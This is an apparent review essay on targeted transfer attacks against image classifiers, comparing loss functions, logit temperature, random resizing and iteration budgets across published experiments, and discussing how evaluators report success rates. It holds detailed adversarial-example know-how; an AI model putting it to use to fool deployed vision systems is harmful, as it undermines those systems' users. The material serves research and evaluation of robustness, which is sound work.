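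Both papers then improve on the baseline. Zeng and colleagues noticed that different models rely on different parts of an image to recognise the target class, so an attack concentrated in one region may miss the region the victim model uses. Their method divides the image into 16 blocks. At each iteration it picks nine blocks at random, places each on an otherwise blank image, and optimises these nine images together with the full one. They hope this will make every part of the image suggest the target class independently.

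Liang and colleagues disturb the surrogate model instead. They build on clean feature mixup (CFM), a 2023 method that mixes the internal features of other, unaltered images into randomly chosen layers. Their method, feature tuning mixup (FTM), adds disturbances that it adjusts during the run to counter the attack, so the image has to produce the target class despite them. A stronger version uses two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate model.

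The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent, all with ResNet50 as the surrogate model.

| Source | Attack | Iterations | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhao and colleagues | Logit baseline | 300 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Logit baseline | 200 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 9.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Logit + blocks | 200 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 22.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | CFM + blocks | 200 | 87.7 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
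| Liang and colleagues | Logit baseline | 300 | 74.7 | 63.2 | 9.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | CFM | 300 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 65.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | FTM, two copies | 300 | 91.4 | 88.1 | 73.4 |

The largest change is on Inception-v3, where the rate rose from 9.0% to 73.4% without more iterations. Part of the increase came from a small adjustment to DI. Liang and colleagues found that resizing the image at every iteration and then scaling it back to its original size was enough for the ordinary logit attack to reach 29.9%. Inception-v3 was therefore less resistant than the 2021 results suggested.

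Transfer from poor surrogate models improved as well. From Inception-v3 to DenseNet121, Liang and colleagues' baseline reached 5.0% and their strongest attack reached 54.4%. With VGG16 as the surrogate model, Zeng and colleagues raised the average over four victims from 7.7% for the logit baseline to 26.1% for CFM with blocks, which is still low. Transfer from ResNet50 to vision transformers, a different family of image models, remains uneven. Liang and colleagues' strongest attack averaged 29.8% over five of them, with individual rates from 6.8% to 58.6%.

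Attacks with equal iteration counts can require different amounts of computation. The block-wise attack processes ten images per iteration, so its 200 iterations take 2,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 200 for its baseline. Zeng and colleagues' main results include only the rates at iteration 200, so we can't tell how much of the gap the baseline could have closed with the same computation. Liang and colleagues show transfer curves for two pairs of models. For one pair, ResNet50 to Inception-v4, a rival method leads early in the run and FTM overtakes it later.

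In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report lower rates for several of the same attacks. After 300 iterations with ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit attack reached 22.8% on VGG16, CFM 54.2% and the block-wise attack 64.2%. These figures are not comparable with the table above because Wang and colleagues used smaller images and a step size of 1.6. Their setting was evidently harder for the logit attack, which produced the target class on only 57.2% of images even on the surrogate, compared with 98.9% for Liang and colleagues' baseline.

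L2T, an attack designed for untargeted use, did better than the targeted methods in its category, with rates of 80.5% on VGG16 and 79.4% on Inception-v3. Against an adversarially trained victim, however, L2T and seven of the other eight attacks in that category scored 0.2% or less. The benchmark's targeted tables give results only at 300 iterations, so they don't show which attacks were still improving.

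Liu, Peng and colleagues plotted the transfer rate against the number of iterations and found that attacks with the most powerful transformations gained a lot beyond 300. They concluded that 300 iterations, which had been enough to correct the old underestimate, was too few for the strongest newer attacks. Their own attack, S4ST, randomly enlarges or shrinks the image at each iteration, alters its colours or flips it, and rescales six blocks separately. After 900 iterations from ResNet50, its transfer rate averaged 83.0% over 14 victim models, seven of them transformers. The run took 1.45 seconds per image on a recent graphics card.

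## Why does transfer keep improving after the surrogate model is already fooled?

A targeted attack often makes the surrogate model predict the target class early in the run, while the transfer rate to the victim model keeps rising for hundreds of iterations. In addition to success rates, Zhao and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave the target class and its rank among the model's predictions. Cross-entropy and the logit loss did equally well on the surrogate model, which soon ranked the target class first with near-certain probability. On the victim model, the logit loss gave the target class a much higher probability and rank than cross-entropy did.

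The surrogate's probability barely reflects this difference because it is already close to 1. A classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With a single competing class, a lead of 10 for the target logit gives a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 100 barely changes it. The logits can therefore keep changing long after the probability has levelled off.

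The direction of the gradient probably explains more of the difference between the losses than its size does, because the standard attack uses only the gradient's signs. The usual explanation, that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, is therefore incomplete. Random resizing also matters, because it slightly changes the optimization problem at each iteration.

### The vanishing-gradient explanation

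Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, introduced this explanation together with the Po+Trip loss, and Zhao and colleagues adopted it. Let $z_j$ be the surrogate model's logit for class j, $p_j$ its probability for that class, and t the target class. Cross-entropy is

$$J_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_t$ is $e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_t$ itself. The two losses therefore have these gradients with respect to the target logit:

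$$\frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial(-z_t)}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

With one competing class, the values are as follows.

| Lead of the target logit | Target probability | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit loss gradient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.000045 | −1 |
| 17 | 0.99999996 | −0.00000004 | −1 |

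On ImageNet, 999 classes compete with the target. If the target's logit led all of them by the same amount, that lead would have to be about 7 larger than with a single competitor to give the target the same probability.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues plot the losses, the gradients and the target logit for 100 random images optimised on ResNet50. They divide each loss and gradient by its value at the first iteration to put the three losses on the same scale. The cross-entropy loss quickly approached zero, while the Po+Trip loss stayed almost constant, with small oscillations. The logit loss kept falling, its gradients stayed relatively large, and the target logit rose very high. These curves confirm that cross-entropy soon has little loss left to reduce, but they do not establish that its shrinking gradient limits transfer.

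### Why a tiny gradient can still produce a full step

Multiplying the whole gradient by 0.00004 leaves every sign unchanged, so with a step of 2 each pixel value still moves by 2. The normalisation in MI also cancels any common factor. A uniformly smaller gradient therefore produces the same image.

Zhao and colleagues argue that Po+Trip gives weaker results because its growing gradient makes the steps too large, so the attack overshoots. The same objection applies here, since a larger gradient does not produce a larger step under the sign rule.

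To see what does differ between the losses, we need the gradient with respect to the pixels, which includes the competing classes. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a competitor's logit is $p_j$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{j\neq t} p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

The competitors' probabilities add up to $1-p_t$, which can be taken out as a factor:

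$$\nabla_x J_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\neq t} q_j \nabla_x z_j\Big], \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) derives an equivalent, unfactored expression for the features in the surrogate model's final layer. The factor $1-p_t$ vanishes, but the sign step ignores it. The bracket gives the direction. Its weights $q_j$ always add up to 1 and do not depend on the target logit, so the bracket does not shrink toward zero as the attack becomes more successful on the surrogate.

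The attack moves against the gradient, so cross-entropy pushes the target logit up and a weighted average of the competing logits down, with the largest competitors getting the most weight. Three competitors with logits of 20, 18 and 15 would get about 88%, 12% and less than 1% of the weight. The logit loss has only $\nabla_x z_t$ in place of the bracket, so it pushes the target logit up and has no term for the others.

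The two losses can therefore lead to different changes to the image. Raising every logit by the same amount lowers the logit loss but leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Cross-entropy also falls when the highest non-target logit is lowered, which has no effect on the logit loss.

### When the size of the gradient still matters

This derivation assumes exact arithmetic, a single surrogate model and one copy of the image per iteration. It also assumes that the attack either uses no momentum or normalises each gradient before accumulating it. If any of these conditions fails, a shrinking gradient can change the direction of the step.

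Li and colleagues' algorithm adds the gradient to the running total without normalising it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gradient has size 0.5 for ten iterations and 0.000045 for the next 290, with a consistent direction in each period. The early gradients add up to 5 and the later ones to 0.013, so the later iterations contribute about a quarter of one percent of the total. The signs of the update would hardly ever change after iteration ten, the rest of the run would be mostly wasted, and the vanishing-gradient explanation would be right. Zhao and colleagues' equation does normalise the gradient, so the objection to their account holds as long as the code behind the experiments follows the equation.

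The standard momentum attack rescales its gradients. Li and colleagues argued that this creates a different problem, because every gradient then counts equally, however weak it was. As evidence, they showed that successive updates still pointed in very similar directions towards the end of a 20-iteration run. They called this "noise curing", meaning that the perturbation sets and stops adapting.

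The measurement is weak evidence that vanishing gradients were the cause. It averages over only ten images, and the average target probability in the plot does not exceed about 0.7, so the factor $1-p_t$ is still at least about 0.3 on average. A running total of gradients also becomes steadier as it grows under any loss, because each new gradient is a smaller share of the total.

Size can also matter because of rounding. Software usually runs these attacks in 32-bit arithmetic and subtracts the largest logit before applying softmax. If a single competitor trails the target by 17, the sum in the denominator is 1 plus about 0.00000004. The next number above 1 that the format can store is about 1.00000012, so the sum rounds to 1 and the target probability becomes exactly 1. The gradient for the target logit is then zero, but the competitor's probability is not, because the format can store a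 number that small on its own. The attack would keep pushing the competitor down at full step size without pushing the target up.

The size of the gradient also matters when an attack sums losses from several models. Suppose the target class leads by 10 on one surrogate model and by 2 on another. The cross-entropy factors are 0.000045 and 0.12, so the second model gets more than 2,600 times the weight, before accounting for differences in the models' own gradients. The logit loss applies no such weighting. The same reweighting happens when an attack sums losses over several transformed copies of an image. Averaging the models' logits first and computing one loss from the average, as Li and colleagues did, avoids the reweighting between models.

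This reweighting could help or harm transfer. It focuses the attack on the model that isn't fooled yet, which might be useful, but a model stops contributing once its target-class probability is near 1.

These exceptions follow from the arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. A direct test would replace cross-entropy with

$$J = -z_t + \log\sum_{j\neq t} e^{z_j}$$

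The gradient of this loss is the bracketed term above without the vanishing factor. If attacks using this loss transferred no better than those using cross-entropy, the problem would be the gradient's direction, whereas if they transferred as well as those using the logit loss, the problem would be its size or rounding. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues report this comparison, but some of their other experiments come close to it.

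### What other losses suggest

The closest substitute is the C&W loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. It is the strongest competitor's logit minus the target logit, and its gradient does not shrink as the target probability approaches 1. The optimisation stops once the target leads by a set margin K. The C&W loss amounts to the test loss above with all the weight on one competitor.

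In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the logit loss beat C&W by a large margin at every setting of K. Increasing K helped up to a point and then made the results worse, while removing K worked about as well as the good settings. In an earlier draft, Zhao and colleagues reported an average disadvantage of 20% for C&W when transferring from ResNet50. A gradient that does not vanish is therefore not enough to match the logit loss.

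Zhao and colleagues suggest that C&W does worse because it also suppresses other classes, which may interfere with raising the target logit. This explanation fits the derivation. They also found that C&W converged slowly and did worse than cross-entropy early in the run, which implies that it did better later. If so, the shrinking gradient may explain part of cross-entropy's disadvantage, but probably not all of it.

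Zhao and colleagues also tested unbounded noise images without momentum, which had harmed performance in that setting. Without a running total of gradients, early gradients cannot outweigh later ones, yet the logit loss still led cross-entropy by 15 to 20 percentage points. Rounding could still have contributed, since unlimited changes may produce very large gaps between logits.

### The margin between the target and other classes

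Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of the surrogate model, ResNet50, over 300 iterations and averaged them over 50 images. They define the logit margin as the target logit minus a competing class's logit, and average it over the 20 strongest competitors. With cross-entropy loss, the logits and the margin rose rapidly for a few iterations. The margin then levelled off at what they describe as around 10, while the target and competing logits drifted down together. The Po+Trip loss produced the same pattern slightly later.

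With the logit loss, by contrast, the target logit and the margin kept growing, and the chart's scale reaches 175, compared with 30 for cross-entropy. The competing classes' logits also rose substantially, as expected from the derivation, because the logit loss ignores them.

Weng and colleagues argue that a larger margin on the surrogate helps the image cross the decision boundaries of other models. As a toy example, suppose the target class's logit starts 6 below the leading class's on the victim model, and this gap closes by 1 for every 10 that the target class gains on the surrogate. The victim model will not predict the target class until the surrogate's logit gap has grown by 60, although the surrogate's probability for the target class will have been close to 1 for most of that time.

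The derivation does not explain why the margin levels off near 10. At that point the vanishing factor is small, but still about a thousand times larger than the level at which 32-bit rounding begins to remove the target's gradient. Momentum without normalisation would explain it, and so might displacement, in which the attack pushes down one competitor and another takes its place, but both explanations are conjectures.

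### Rescaling the logits

Weng and colleagues tested whether keeping cross-entropy from saturating would improve transfer. Their simplest remedy divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. When T is 5, a logit lead of 10 shrinks to 2, so the target probability approaches 1 much later.

They also tried two methods that do not require choosing a temperature. The margin method divides the logits at each iteration by the gap between the two highest. Once the target class has the highest logit, its rescaled lead over the second-highest is always 1, which keeps its probability below 0.74. The angle method replaces cross-entropy with a loss that minimizes the angle between the image's final-layer features and the surrogate model's weights for the target class, regardless of the length of either.

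The table gives targeted transfer rates to DenseNet121, in percent, after 20, 100 and 300 iterations, averaged over five runs. Every attack used MI, TI and DI.

| Loss | From ResNet50 | From VGG16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 13.2 / 16.0 / 19.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 (ordinary) | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 34.2 / 62.8 / 67.7 | 1.8 / 1.9 / 1.6 |
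| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3 / 69.9 / 77.8 | 3.3 / 7.6 / 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 31.6 / 68.5 / 77.0 | 3.4 / 10.5 / 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 30.4 / 65.6 / 74.3 | 3.6 / 12.7 / 13.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 30.0 / 64.7 / 72.3 | 3.4 / 11.8 / 13.9 |
| Logit loss | 31.4 / 64.0 / 71.8 | 3.5 / 12.0 / 13.9 |
| Margin method | 33.3 / 65.8 / 76.5 | 3.5 / 12.5 / 14.5 |
| Angle method | 38.9 / 72.5 / 77.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.5 |

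With ResNet50 as the surrogate, dividing the logits by 5 in the cross-entropy loss raised the transfer success rate at 300 iterations from 42.7% to 77.8%, 6 points higher than the logit loss. At iteration 20, the two versions of cross-entropy were only about 6 points apart, so most of the benefit came from later iterations.

Weng and colleagues attribute the gain to a margin that keeps growing. But temperature changes the direction of the gradient as well as its size. With temperature, the gradient becomes

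$$\nabla_x J_T = -\frac{1-p_t^{(T)}}{T}\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j\neq t} q_j^{(T)}\nabla_x z_j\Big], \qquad q_j^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k/T}}$$

where $p_t^{(T)}$ is the target probability after dividing the logits by T. The sign step ignores the fraction in front, but it does not ignore the new weights. At T = 5, the three competitors with logits of 20, 18 and 15 would receive about 49%, 33% and 18% of the weight, instead of nearly all of it going to the first two. A higher temperature therefore spreads the downward push over more classes.

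At very high temperatures, all the competitors receive almost equal weight. Weng and colleagues point out that the classifier's weight vectors for all 1,000 classes sum to nearly zero, so the competitors' contributions nearly cancel. This leaves roughly the logit loss gradient divided by T, and the sign step removes the effect of that division. The results agree closely. From ResNet50, T = 100 gives 72.3% and the logit loss gives 71.8%, while both give 13.9% from VGG16.

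One reading of the table is that ordinary cross-entropy suppresses the few highest-scoring competing classes too strongly, while the logit loss does not suppress any of them. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, a loss between the two works best. This reading would also fit the poor results of the C&W loss, which concentrates on a single competing class. The experiment does not prove it, because a higher temperature also keeps the gradient from vanishing, which would matter if the code accumulated raw gradients.

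The best temperature also depends on the surrogate model. In the journal version, Weng and colleagues report the best overall results at T = 5 for ResNet-50 and T = 10 for the shallower ResNet-18, and at T = 20 for VGG-19 and T = 50 for the shallower VGG-16. They conclude that shallower networks of the same type need higher temperatures, but the comparison covers only four networks, and neighbouring temperatures often gave similar results.

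A larger target logit does not always mean better transfer. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, images made at T = 5 had much lower logits than those made with the logit loss, yet they transferred better. Weng, Luo and Li (2024) therefore revised the earlier account in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration and Truncated Feature Mixing*, noting that it had neglected the standard deviation of the logits. Their newer method uses both the margin and the standard deviation, since a margin of 10 means less when the logits are widely spread than when they are close together.

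The remedies also differ in how well they work on difficult targets. When the target was the class that the model originally ranked last, attacks transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121 reached it on 7.0% of images with ordinary cross-entropy, 23.0% with the margin method, 52.4% with the logit loss, 62.5% with T = 10 and 66.3% with the angle method. The margin method may have done worse than the other remedies because it divides the logits by the gap between the two leading classes, which need not include the target until the target ranks first. If that gap is below 1, dividing by it enlarges the logits, as a temperature below 1 does, and such temperatures did badly in the main test.

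### Whether to push the original class down

Several researchers think that a targeted attack should at least suppress the image's original class. Li and colleagues found that targeted images often stayed close to their true class, so they designed the triplet term in Po+Trip to address this. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) similarly objects that the logit loss does nothing to stop the original class's logit from rising along with the target's, and proposes a balanced logit loss that takes both into account.

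This seems to conflict with the view that suppressing other classes hinders transfer, but both can be true if it matters which class the attack suppresses. C&W lowers the logit of whichever non-target class scores highest on the surrogate model at that iteration, and a different class may score highest on the victim model. The original class is a more predictable competitor, because a victim model that classifies the unaltered image correctly starts with that class ranked first.

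### How random resizing makes later iterations useful

The choice of loss can't be the whole explanation, since cross-entropy also gained from long runs when the attack used DI.

Without DI, once the surrogate model predicts the target class with near certainty, further steps can still raise the target logit, but they may only add to the overfitting. With DI, the aim is to lower the average loss over many resized and shifted versions of the image:

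$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[J(D(x'),t)\big]$$

where the expectation is over the random transformation D and x′ must stay within the perturbation bound. Each iteration samples only one transformation. The settings that Xie and colleagues used allow roughly 10,000 combinations of size and position. At a transformation probability of 0.5, a 20-iteration run tries about 10 of them and a 300-iteration run about 150. Many of these versions are nearly alike, so the attack does not need to try them all, but ten is a small sample.

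The surrogate model can also be nearly certain about the unaltered image but less certain about some resized copies. In the CAAD 2018 experiments, the attack with random preprocessing needed hundreds of iterations to fully fool even its surrogate models. Some of the late improvement in transfer may therefore come from unfinished ordinary optimisation, even though the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered image makes it look complete. Measuring the surrogate's confidence on fresh random copies throughout the run would show how much.

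This view may also explain why MI and DI work well together. With the usual decay factor of 1, the running total approximates the average gradient over many versions of the image. Changes that help on only one version tend to cancel, while those that help on most versions accumulate. Without random transformations, momentum averages over much less varied gradients. The transfer results are consistent with this mechanism but are not a direct test of it.

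### Features of the target class

Random resizing explains why an adversarial image should still work when it is resized, but not why it should work on the victim model, which is a different network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that targeted perturbations transfer when they contain features of the target class that many networks recognise. An untargeted attack only has to disrupt the correct prediction, so it can exploit patterns that mean nothing to a person. A targeted attack has to make an unknown network predict one particular class, and shared features are a more reliable way to do that.

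Zhao and colleagues' main evidence is that the finished images in the test on unbounded noise images showed recognisable traces of the target class. The researchers do not expect such patterns to change what a person sees in the photograph when the perturbation stays within the usual bound of 16.

*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) makes the related claim that an attack which optimises only the final label leaves high-level features of the original class in the image, and that this limits transfer. Features from the middle layers carry over better between networks, so the paper recommends using them as well as the label.

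Zhao and colleagues also tested whether one perturbation could work on many photographs. For each ImageNet class, they started from a plain grey image, ran the attack for 300 iterations towards that class, and added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 test images. On ResNet50, the average success rate was 22.8% with the logit loss and 9.2% with cross-entropy. On VGG16, the rates were 65.9% and 20.1%. Since the perturbation did not depend on the photographs, it must have carried much of the evidence for the target class by itself.

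These rates apparently describe success on the same model that produced the perturbation, so they measure how well a perturbation generalizes across images, not across models. VGG16 had by far the highest rate in this test but was one of the worst surrogate models for transfer. A pattern can represent the target class very effectively for one network without being the pattern that other networks use to recognize that class.

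The feature account would explain the slow improvement if early iterations found changes specific to the surrogate and later ones gradually built features that other models share. But Zhao and colleagues show only finished perturbations, so we can't tell from their images when the target-class patterns appear or whether the patterns grow as the transfer rate rises.

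## When do extra iterations stop helping, and can an attacker know when to stop?

The transfer rate of targeted attacks that randomise the input usually levels off after hundreds of iterations. Running them longer wastes computing time but seems to do little harm. The evidence that extra iterations can lower the transfer rate comes mainly from untargeted attacks, and is clearest when the victim model is adversarially trained. An attacker cannot see when the transfer rate to the victim model levels off or falls, and the signals available on the surrogate model are a poor guide.

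### Momentum attacks that peak within ten iterations

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the usual perturbation bound of 16. It has the same lead author as *On Success and Simplicity*, but it ran them all as untargeted attacks because most achieve little targeted transfer.

Three of the 23 attacks, MI, NI and PI, peaked early, and all three rely on momentum. MI is the momentum attack described above. NI computes the gradient at the point to which the accumulated momentum would carry the image. PI also computes it at a point ahead, but finds that point using only the most recent gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate model and three other networks as victims, all three converged within ten iterations. Continuing to 100 brought no improvement and sometimes lowered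 the success rate, so the researchers advise stopping such attacks early.

The team also varied how many past gradients the look-ahead used, from one (the PI method) to 100 (the NI method), and success fell as the number grew. Old gradients may therefore be part of the problem, although this test changed only the look-ahead and not the running total that sets the step.

These curves extend the momentum paper's older test, which stopped at ten iterations, and suggest that ten was a reasonable budget for untargeted momentum attacks. They provide little evidence about attacks that randomise the input. In the 2022 evaluation, Zhao and colleagues ran each attack with only its core component, so none of the three momentum attacks included DI. Momentum without random preprocessing had also gained almost nothing from long targeted runs.

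### Plain attacks that level off

Two papers from 2026 report similar behaviour for PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes the same signed steps as I-FGSM. The same three researchers wrote both, so the results are not independent. Each paper proposes a bilevel attack, in which an inner optimisation alters the image and an outer one looks for a better starting perturbation. Both papers use plain PGD as a baseline.

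In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) ran untargeted PGD from ResNet-50 for 10, 20 and 40 iterations and tested the resulting examples on ten victim models. The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from their results for each victim.

| Victim models | 10 iterations | 20 iterations | 40 iterations |
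|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four convolutional networks | 20.1 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Three transformers | 9.4 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| All ten | 13.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

Overall, the results plateau, with a slight loss at the end. On the ordinary convolutional networks and the transformers, 40 iterations still did a little better than ten. Only the adversarially trained group ended below its starting point. All three victims in that group declined, though by at most about one percentage point each.

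In a second comparison in the same paper, where rates were lower throughout, PGD fell from 8.24% after 10 backward passes to 8.00% after 40. RAP, another attack in that comparison, searches for regions where the surrogate's loss is flat. It rose from 5.44% with 40 backward passes to 9.68% with 400, so PGD's early plateau does not hold for untargeted attacks in general.

The companion paper, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026), tracks the loss on the surrogate model and on the victim, Inception-v3. Untargeted PGD quickly improved the surrogate's loss, but the victim's loss soon leveled off. This supports the idea of an early plateau but does not establish a decline in transfer, because the curves show losses rather than success rates.

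Liu and colleagues argue that the plateau occurs because PGD drifts out of the region that natural images occupy, near which different models tend to agree, and into one where the models' decision boundaries differ. One of their remedies shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again before computing each gradient. With ten iterations of PGD, this alone raised the average success rate over 12 victims from 15.2% to 20.2%. The improvement fits their explanation, but it comes from a single short budget, so it doesn't show that drift stops longer PGD runs from improving.

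In the researchers' full method, extra rounds of the outer optimisation helped at first, but they warn that too many may overfit to the surrogate, and they settled on three.

The companion paper also includes targeted results, but they don't show when targeted attacks level off, because most have barely started to transfer at the budget it used. With ten iterations and about half the usual perturbation bound, PGD reached the target class on 0.01% of images on average, and the best combination of methods reached it on 2.78%.

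### Watching the surrogate and the victim together

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether an attacker could use the surrogate's success rate or loss to decide when to stop.

The SMIMI-FGSM attack combines momentum across iterations with gradient information from different regions of the image. Each image was optimised on four surrogate models together, with a perturbation bound of 16, and tested on victim models outside that set. The test images were 100 ImageNet photographs that all the victim models classified correctly. Success on the surrogates, the surrogates' loss and success on the victim were recorded after every iteration.

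They report two cases:

| Measurement | Targeted attack on DenseNet201, an ordinary victim | Untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the surrogates | Reaches 100% almost immediately | Reaches 100% almost immediately |
| Loss on the surrogates | Keeps falling slightly after transfer has levelled off | Keeps rising towards its limit until the end |
| Success on the victim | Levels off after about 500 to 750 seconds | Peaks at around ten iterations |

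The loss moves in opposite directions because the targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class, while the untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class. Both attacks keep making progress on their own objectives after their effect on the victim model has stopped growing.

The targeted attack took 500 to 750 seconds per batch of five images, or 100 to 150 seconds per image. Suya and colleagues gave each batch 30 minutes, so this falls within the first half of the run. Running time depends on the hardware and the attack, so this figure can't be converted into a recommended number of iterations.

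An attacker who follows the natural rule of stopping once the image fools every surrogate would stop far too early. Success on the victim keeps rising well past that point, which Suya and colleagues find intriguing. The logit margins described earlier offer one explanation: the surrogate's predicted label stops changing long before its logits do.

Waiting for the surrogate's loss to converge would work tolerably well for targeted attacks, which would run longer than necessary but still end on the plateau. Untargeted attacks would run well past their peak under the same rule and produce worse images. Suya and colleagues therefore advise against using surrogate success or surrogate loss to decide when to stop, and leave the search for a better signal to future work.

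The two cases differ in both the attacker's goal and the type of victim, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors. The early peak may be due more to the victim's adversarial training than to the attack being untargeted. The PGD results above suggest this, since adversarially trained victims were again the only group to end with a loss. A plausible reason is that all four surrogates were ordinary networks, so later iterations would refine changes that affect ordinary networks but have little effect on adversarially trained ones.

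The step size may also have affected when the peak occurred. Suya and colleagues set it to the bound divided by the conventional number of iterations, 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones, which gives steps of 1.6 and 0.4. If they kept these steps for the longer runs, an untargeted perturbation could not reach the edge of the bound before the tenth iteration, and some of the rise up to that point would come from the perturbation growing. A smaller step might have moved the peak to a later iteration.

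In the targeted case, the perturbation could reach the edge of the bound by iteration 40. Running the attack for longer raised its success on DenseNet201 from about 75% to about 85%, so that gain probably came from rearranging the perturbation within the bound.

### What the evaluator knows and the attacker does not

Researchers have access to the victim models in their experiments, so they can test the image from every iteration and plot where transfer flattens or declines. An attacker has to choose an iteration before seeing any result from the victim model.

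Suya and colleagues also recommend running attacks until their success rates plateau, and Zhao and colleagues, in the 2022 evaluation, recommend publishing a curve of transfer against iterations. Both are good advice for evaluators, but an attacker can't follow either for the model they want to fool. This is hardly a problem in white-box attacks, where the attacker can inspect the victim model and watch the attack converge on it.

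An attacker who reads that momentum attacks peak within ten iterations can adopt ten as a stopping rule. But the rule comes from experiments on other victim models, so it works only if the new victim behaves like them. Applying it to targeted attacks with random preprocessing would repeat the mistake of stopping too early, which made targeted transfer look difficult.

### Why the best point on a curve is too high

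If a paper reports the highest transfer rate measured across iterations, that number will tend to be too high. This is true even if the attack has reached a plateau, because the measured rate still fluctuates and choosing the highest value selects an upward fluctuation.

Take an attack that succeeds on 80% of images in the long run, whichever late iteration the attacker chooses. A test on 100 images has a standard error of

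$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. Now suppose the researcher measures the rate at five checkpoints, each with its own independent set of 100 images, and reports the best. The largest of five independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 1.16 standard errors above zero. The reported rate would therefore exceed the true one by about 4.7 points on average, giving 84.7% for an attack that really succeeds 80% of the time.

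In practice, all the checkpoints use the same images, which makes the bias smaller. If the 100 images happen to be easy, the rates at all five checkpoints are too high, and picking the best checkpoint doesn't add to that shared error. It adds bias only through differences between checkpoints, which come from images on which the attack succeeds at one checkpoint and fails at another.

Let ρ be the correlation between an image's success at one checkpoint and its success at another, and assume it is the same for every pair. The expected excess is then roughly

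$$1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose that, for any two checkpoints, 76 of the 100 images succeed at both, four only at the first and four only at the second. Each checkpoint then has a rate of 80%, and ρ is 0.75. The square root halves the bias, from 4.7 points to about 2.3. If the same 80 images succeeded at every checkpoint, the bias would disappear. The error from having only 100 images would remain, but it would be as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

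Using more test images also reduces the bias. With 1,000 images, the standard error at an 80% success rate is about 1.3 points, and the best score among five independent checkpoints would be about 1.5 points too high. Testing more checkpoints increases the bias again, but neighbouring iterations produce such similar images that 100 consecutive checkpoints are equivalent to far fewer than 100 independent ones.

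Success rates can still fluctuate considerably on shared images. In a longer targeted run by Suya and colleagues, the success rate of an attack called MIDI-FGSM on DenseNet201 rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, then moved between 70% and 80%. With 100 images, at least ten must have changed from success to failure or back between the high and low points. Reporting 80% instead of a figure near the middle of that range would add about five points. An attack with a steadier curve would gain less, so reporting each attack's best point can favour the more erratic one.

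Reporting the peak can also overstate what an attacker would achieve, even when measured on many images, because the best number of iterations can differ between victims. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack transfers to one victim at 60% after 50 iterations and 50% after 300, and to another at 30% and 50%. Each victim's best result gives an average of 55%. But an attacker who doesn't know which victim they face must pick one budget, and will average 45% with 50 iterations or 50% with 300.

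The most generous way to count successes is to include every image that fooled the victim at any checkpoint. In the example with 76 shared successes, two checkpoints with success rates of 80% each would give 84% by this count. An attacker could achieve that only by sending both versions of each image. This may be realistic in some situations, but it gives the attack two attempts per image, so any competing attack should get two as well.

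Settings other than the iteration count can introduce the same bias. In their 2026 companion paper, Liu and colleagues chose to run three outer rounds based on ablation results. If those ablations used the same victims and images as the main comparison, the choice relied on information an attacker would lack. They used the same setting against every victim, so the bias is probably much smaller than if they had picked the best round for each.

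### Choosing a stopping point without the victim

The simplest remedy is to fix the iteration budget in advance. The researcher chooses a number such as 300, runs every image for that many iterations and reports the final success rate, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. An attacker can do the same, so the reported rate is achievable. The researcher can still publish the whole curve, provided nobody quotes its peak as the result.

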